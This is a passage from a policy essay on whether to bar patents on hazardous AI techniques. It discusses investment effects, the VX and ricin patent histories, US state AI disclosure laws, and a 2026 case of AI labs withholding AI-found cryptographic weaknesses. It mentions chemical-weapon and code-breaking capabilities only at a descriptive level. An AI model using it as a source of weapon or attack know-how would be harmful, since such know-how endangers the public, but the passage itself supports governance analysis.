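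A more serious objection is that a patent bar could discourage investors. The National Science Board observes that new companies may seek patents to help obtain financing, because investors may see them as valuable assets and signs of future profit. In Taylor's survey, investors said that the Supreme Court's limits on patents had reduced investment, though in software their behavior changed less than their answers suggested. But investors might take a bar on patenting hazardous AI techniques as a sign that Congress would soon ban the work itself, and withdraw from companies that had never planned to patent anything. If no ban followed, some of the money would probably return.

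The total effect depends mostly on how much of the work start-ups do. Suppose that frontier developers do half of it, large companies with many patents a quarter, start-ups a tenth, and the other three groups a twentieth each. With the ranges in the table, a bar would reduce the total by between 0.5 and 5 per cent. If start-ups did half the work and the other groups kept their relative shares, the reduction would be between about 2.5 and 12 per cent. A bar would therefore have the most effect on a technique that a small company can afford to develop but cannot easily keep secret.

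## Who gains and who loses when a dangerous technique goes unpublished

When an ordinary invention stays secret, nearly everyone except its owner loses. When a dangerous technique stays secret, some of the people who miss out would have used it to cause harm, and everyone else is better off because those people don't have it.

| Group | If the inventor publishes | If the technique stays secret |
|---|---|---|
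| The inventor | Gets credit, but rivals can copy unless there is a patent | Keeps a lead for as long as the secret lasts |
| Follow-on inventors | Can build on the technique | May repeat the work or never think of it |
| Safety researchers | Can test the technique and prepare defences | Must discover the danger themselves or wait for an attack |
| Regulators | Learn of the technique when everyone else does | Depend on reports and inspections |
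| Criminals with little expertise | Get instructions they could not have written | Must steal the technique or do without |
| Foreign state laboratories | Save some research time | Can still invent it or spy |

Publication probably helps people with little expertise the most. A capable government that has to work alone loses only time, perhaps two or three years in the case of the gas centrifuge.

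Suppose, as an invented example, that a new way of breaking into computers would do $10 billion of damage if attackers had it and nobody had prepared. If the inventor keeps it secret, there is a 30 per cent chance that attackers will discover it anyway, so the expected damage is $3 billion. If the inventor publishes it, attackers certainly have it, but defenders can start repairing their systems. Publishing is the better choice if they protect 80 per cent of the systems in time, because the damage falls to $2 billion, but not if they protect only half, because the damage is then $5 billion.

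Telling only the defenders may be even better. If they protect half the systems and attackers still have a 30 per cent chance of finding the technique, the expected damage is $1.5 billion. This assumes that the warning doesn't leak and that it can reach enough people, which is hard when millions of organisations use the same software.

The example leaves out the value of follow-on inventions, which can be large when a technique also has peaceful uses. It also assumes that a defence exists. The case for publishing a recipe for a poison is much weaker, because nobody can send out a fix as they can for software.

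### Published patents that caused alarm

In June 1962 the British government applied for a patent on a process for making a group of chemicals that includes the nerve agent VX. The Patent Office kept the application secret because the War Office had told it the invention was secret. In 1973 the Ministry of Defence said that the Patent Office no longer had to prohibit publication. A defence minister, William Rodgers, told Parliament in January 1975 that the ministry had considered national security before deciding this (Hansard, 1975).

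The decision caused a public outcry. Hansard records that Members of Parliament asked what the ministry would do in response and when it would report on a review of its declassification procedures. A ministerial group on nerve gas patents met twice between February and April 1975, according to The National Archives' *Ministerial Group on Nerve Gas Patents*.

Rodgers also explained, in an answer printed in Hansard the next day, that Britain did not grant patents on classified inventions. His ministry had about 400 patents in force and about 90 secret applications. By November 1978 it had about 570 and 100 (Hansard, 1978). The alarm had not ended by then. *New Scientist* had just published an article about information that terrorists might find useful, and the British Library had taken steps to restrict access to it, according to a minister's reply in Hansard (1978).

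The US Army received a patent on a method of producing the poison ricin, also in 1962. Patent Librarian's *Patent Mystery* (2010), a blog post by a specialist in patent records, traces what happened to the document. The patent attracted little attention for forty years, and only two later patents cited it. In February 2003 a New York television station criticised the patent office for letting the public read it, and several politicians asked questions. The office removed the patent from its website that year, and no explanation is easy to find.

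The removal came too late, because other collections still held copies. In 2004 FBI agents found a copy, along with ingredients for ricin, in the home of a Maryland man they were investigating for threats. He later pleaded guilty to possessing a biological weapon. Security experts had already dismissed the idea that the patent threatened public safety. The case shows that at least one person with dangerous intentions obtained the patent, but it does not prove the experts wrong, since he may have learned nothing useful from it.

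The ricin patent was cited only twice in forty years. It did little for later inventors, so even a small risk of misuse outweighs the benefit of having published it. The owner's rights would have expired in 1979 under the seventeen-year rule, but the text is still in circulation.

A patent bar on chemical weapons would have removed both governments' reason to put these descriptions in an application that might later become public. Either government could still have released the same information in another form. In each case, the important decision was made by officials who could have kept the document secret, and in Britain they considered security and released it anyway.

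### What a patent would tell an overseer of AI

If lawmakers refused patents on hazardous AI techniques, regulators would lose very little information about the field, because patent applications are slow to appear and leave out most of what regulators need to know.

The US patent office usually publishes an application after 18 months, but an applicant who agrees not to seek patents abroad can ask the office to delay publication until it grants the patent. If Anthropic had filed an application on the day it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June 2024, the public could have read it in December 2025, ten months after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

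A patent application need not include the computer code, the training data or the *weights*, the numbers that a model learns during training. Lawyers also write the claims, which define what the owner can stop others from doing, as broadly as they think the patent office will accept. A regulator reading a claim that covers many ways of training a model would not know which one the company used. The regulator also would not learn from the application whether the technique was in a product, how dangerous it had proved in tests or who had access to it.

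Officials can still use patents to see which companies are working on a subject, and they would lose that information if patents were refused. But OpenAI and Anthropic file so few applications that officials relying on patents would already be missing much of the most advanced work.

Several American states have passed laws requiring AI developers to disclose safety information, whether or not they hold patents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The New York details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

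| Law | What large developers must provide | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Patent law | A description of an invention, if they choose to apply | Usually public 18 months after filing |
| California SB 53 | A public safety framework, a report on each new frontier model and reports of serious safety incidents | Model reports by the day of release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
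| New York RAISE Act | A public safety framework and reports of serious safety incidents | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent audit | Every year from 2028 |

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. California also protects employees who report serious dangers.

These laws still let companies keep trade secrets. In California, a company may remove them from the documents it publishes, along with anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the complete text for five years. New York also lets companies remove trade secrets. An auditor can see more than the public does, as METR did when it examined research at Anthropic. Overseers may therefore learn more from audits like those in Illinois than from any published document.

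The laws have gaps. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer. The law also counts some later training, so a few of these may still qualify. A secret method that makes training more efficient could also put a model below the threshold, so that its release requires no report. In California and New York, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework.

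A start-up that built a hacking tool on top of someone else's model would probably escape all of these duties. Start-ups are also the AI companies most likely to become more secretive under a patent bar. If lawmakers want to know what start-ups are doing, they will need a reporting rule based on what a technique can do rather than on the size of the company or the model.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

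In late 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI withheld dangerous findings, although no patent rule was involved. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies disclosed this in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

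The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact discovery dates. They also said they were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Journalists reported a pause in the research, which the statement did not announce. Unnamed sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post, said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. One source said that Anthropic had been holding off since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported the request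 but could not tell whether every company had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

Refusing patents would have changed none of this. US law probably does not allow a patent on a mathematical weakness, and the companies had reasons other than patents to look for one and to keep it secret.

Anthropic seems to have withheld only the cryptography findings that put systems in use at risk. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which Anthropic published in July, describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, reports that Anthropic shared another set of findings privately in November. Anthropic then published them at the end of the month. These findings concerned lattices,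 the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum standards, and the attack would have needed an impossibly large quantum computer.

People could protect themselves without knowing how the attacks worked. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), three federal bodies announced on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Google and the software organisation Mozilla also accelerated their plans. Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

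This is close to telling only the defenders, but it had drawbacks. Knodel describes about ten days of rumours that made it seem as if "the sky was falling", and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, dropped sharply after the announcement. Outside experts could not check how serious the weaknesses were. Foreign laboratories also learned from the announcement that AI could find such weaknesses, much as Flyorov inferred from the silence of American physicists that a bomb might be possible.

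Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

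Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her case. If other laboratories are close behind, a pause gives attackers more time to find such weaknesses first. A pause may also leave the replacement standards less thoroughly tested just as everyone adopts them. The cryptographer Matthew Green had made a similar point in July, writing that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking (quoted in Willison, 2026).

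The case for a pause is that spies can't steal a method that a company has not yet developed. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If a foreign government is years behind in its own research but good at spying, a pause of several months is worthwhile because it gives the most important systems time to change their encryption. If it is only months behind, Goldwasser is right. The public evidence doesn't show which is true, though the companies stressed that "American labs are not the only research labs".

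Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering going further by requiring security clearances and a first look at any important findings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. The US government tried to control advanced encryption programs in the 1990s and failed. A clearance rule would bring AI research closer to the system that governed gas centrifuges, under which few people could work on them and private companies fell behind.

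### Rewarding inventors without publishing the invention

Lawmakers could reward inventors without requiring publication, so that a dangerous technique stays confidential but its inventor still has a reason to tell someone about it.

Governments could require inventors to report hazardous techniques confidentially to a regulator, as nuclear inventors do. But the regulator may want to use the techniques itself. The NSA, for example, breaks codes, so it has a reason to leave weaknesses unfixed, and seeing every discovery first would give it a large collection of them. A central file of dangerous methods would also be a valuable target for spies.

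Lawmakers could reduce the conflict of interest by sending reports to a civilian agency and setting a deadline for warning the people at risk. In the US, several agencies already decide together whether to tell a manufacturer about a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work, though the NSA runs the secretariat for these reviews. The reports could also leave out the method, since a regulator can warn the public if it knows what a technique does and which systems it affects. Inspectors could read the method at the company. This would limit what spies could steal from the agency, but companies would still have to guard their own copies.

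The government could offer prizes or compensation to inventors who report a dangerous technique and agree not to sell or publish it. But if lawmakers refuse patents to discourage the research, a generous payment restores the incentive to do it.

Setting the right payment can sometimes solve this problem. The simple part from the earlier example costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million without a patent. A firm that has already developed it would rather accept $6 million than keep it, but no firm would spend $10 million to get $6 million. A payment between $4 million and $10 million would therefore persuade firms to give up finished inventions without encouraging them to develop new ones.

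This does not work for the coating, which also costs $10 million but is worth $15 million as a trade secret. The government would have to offer more than $15 million, which would make such research even more attractive. Payments are therefore least useful where inventors can profit most from secrecy. They also become riskier as AI makes research cheaper, because a payment that was once less than the cost of an invention may later exceed it. Paying for defences, such as a way of detecting an attack, avoids much of this problem, although people who work on defences often have to study the attack first.

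A government could grant the patent but keep the text secret for a fixed period, so that the inventor gets the reward and the public eventually gets the knowledge. However, the British nerve agent application stayed secret for about eleven years, and its release still caused alarm because the agent was as dangerous as before.

A delay in publication works better if it ends when the danger does. An attack on an old cipher could be published once nearly everyone has replaced the cipher. But someone who recorded encrypted messages years earlier could still use the attack to read them, so the delay should also last until those messages are no longer sensitive.

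Officials who control the date may never choose to publish, since nobody will blame them for keeping a secret too long. The 25 sealed bomb applications were still secret more than thirty years after the war. A law could require officials to justify each extension, as Congress once considered for reactor secrets. A secret patent is also hard to enforce, because rivals cannot avoid infringing one they are not allowed to read, so the inventor would probably need a government payment as well for as long as the delay lasts. No delay would make it safe to publish a nerve agent, so in that case the payment would have to replace the patent.
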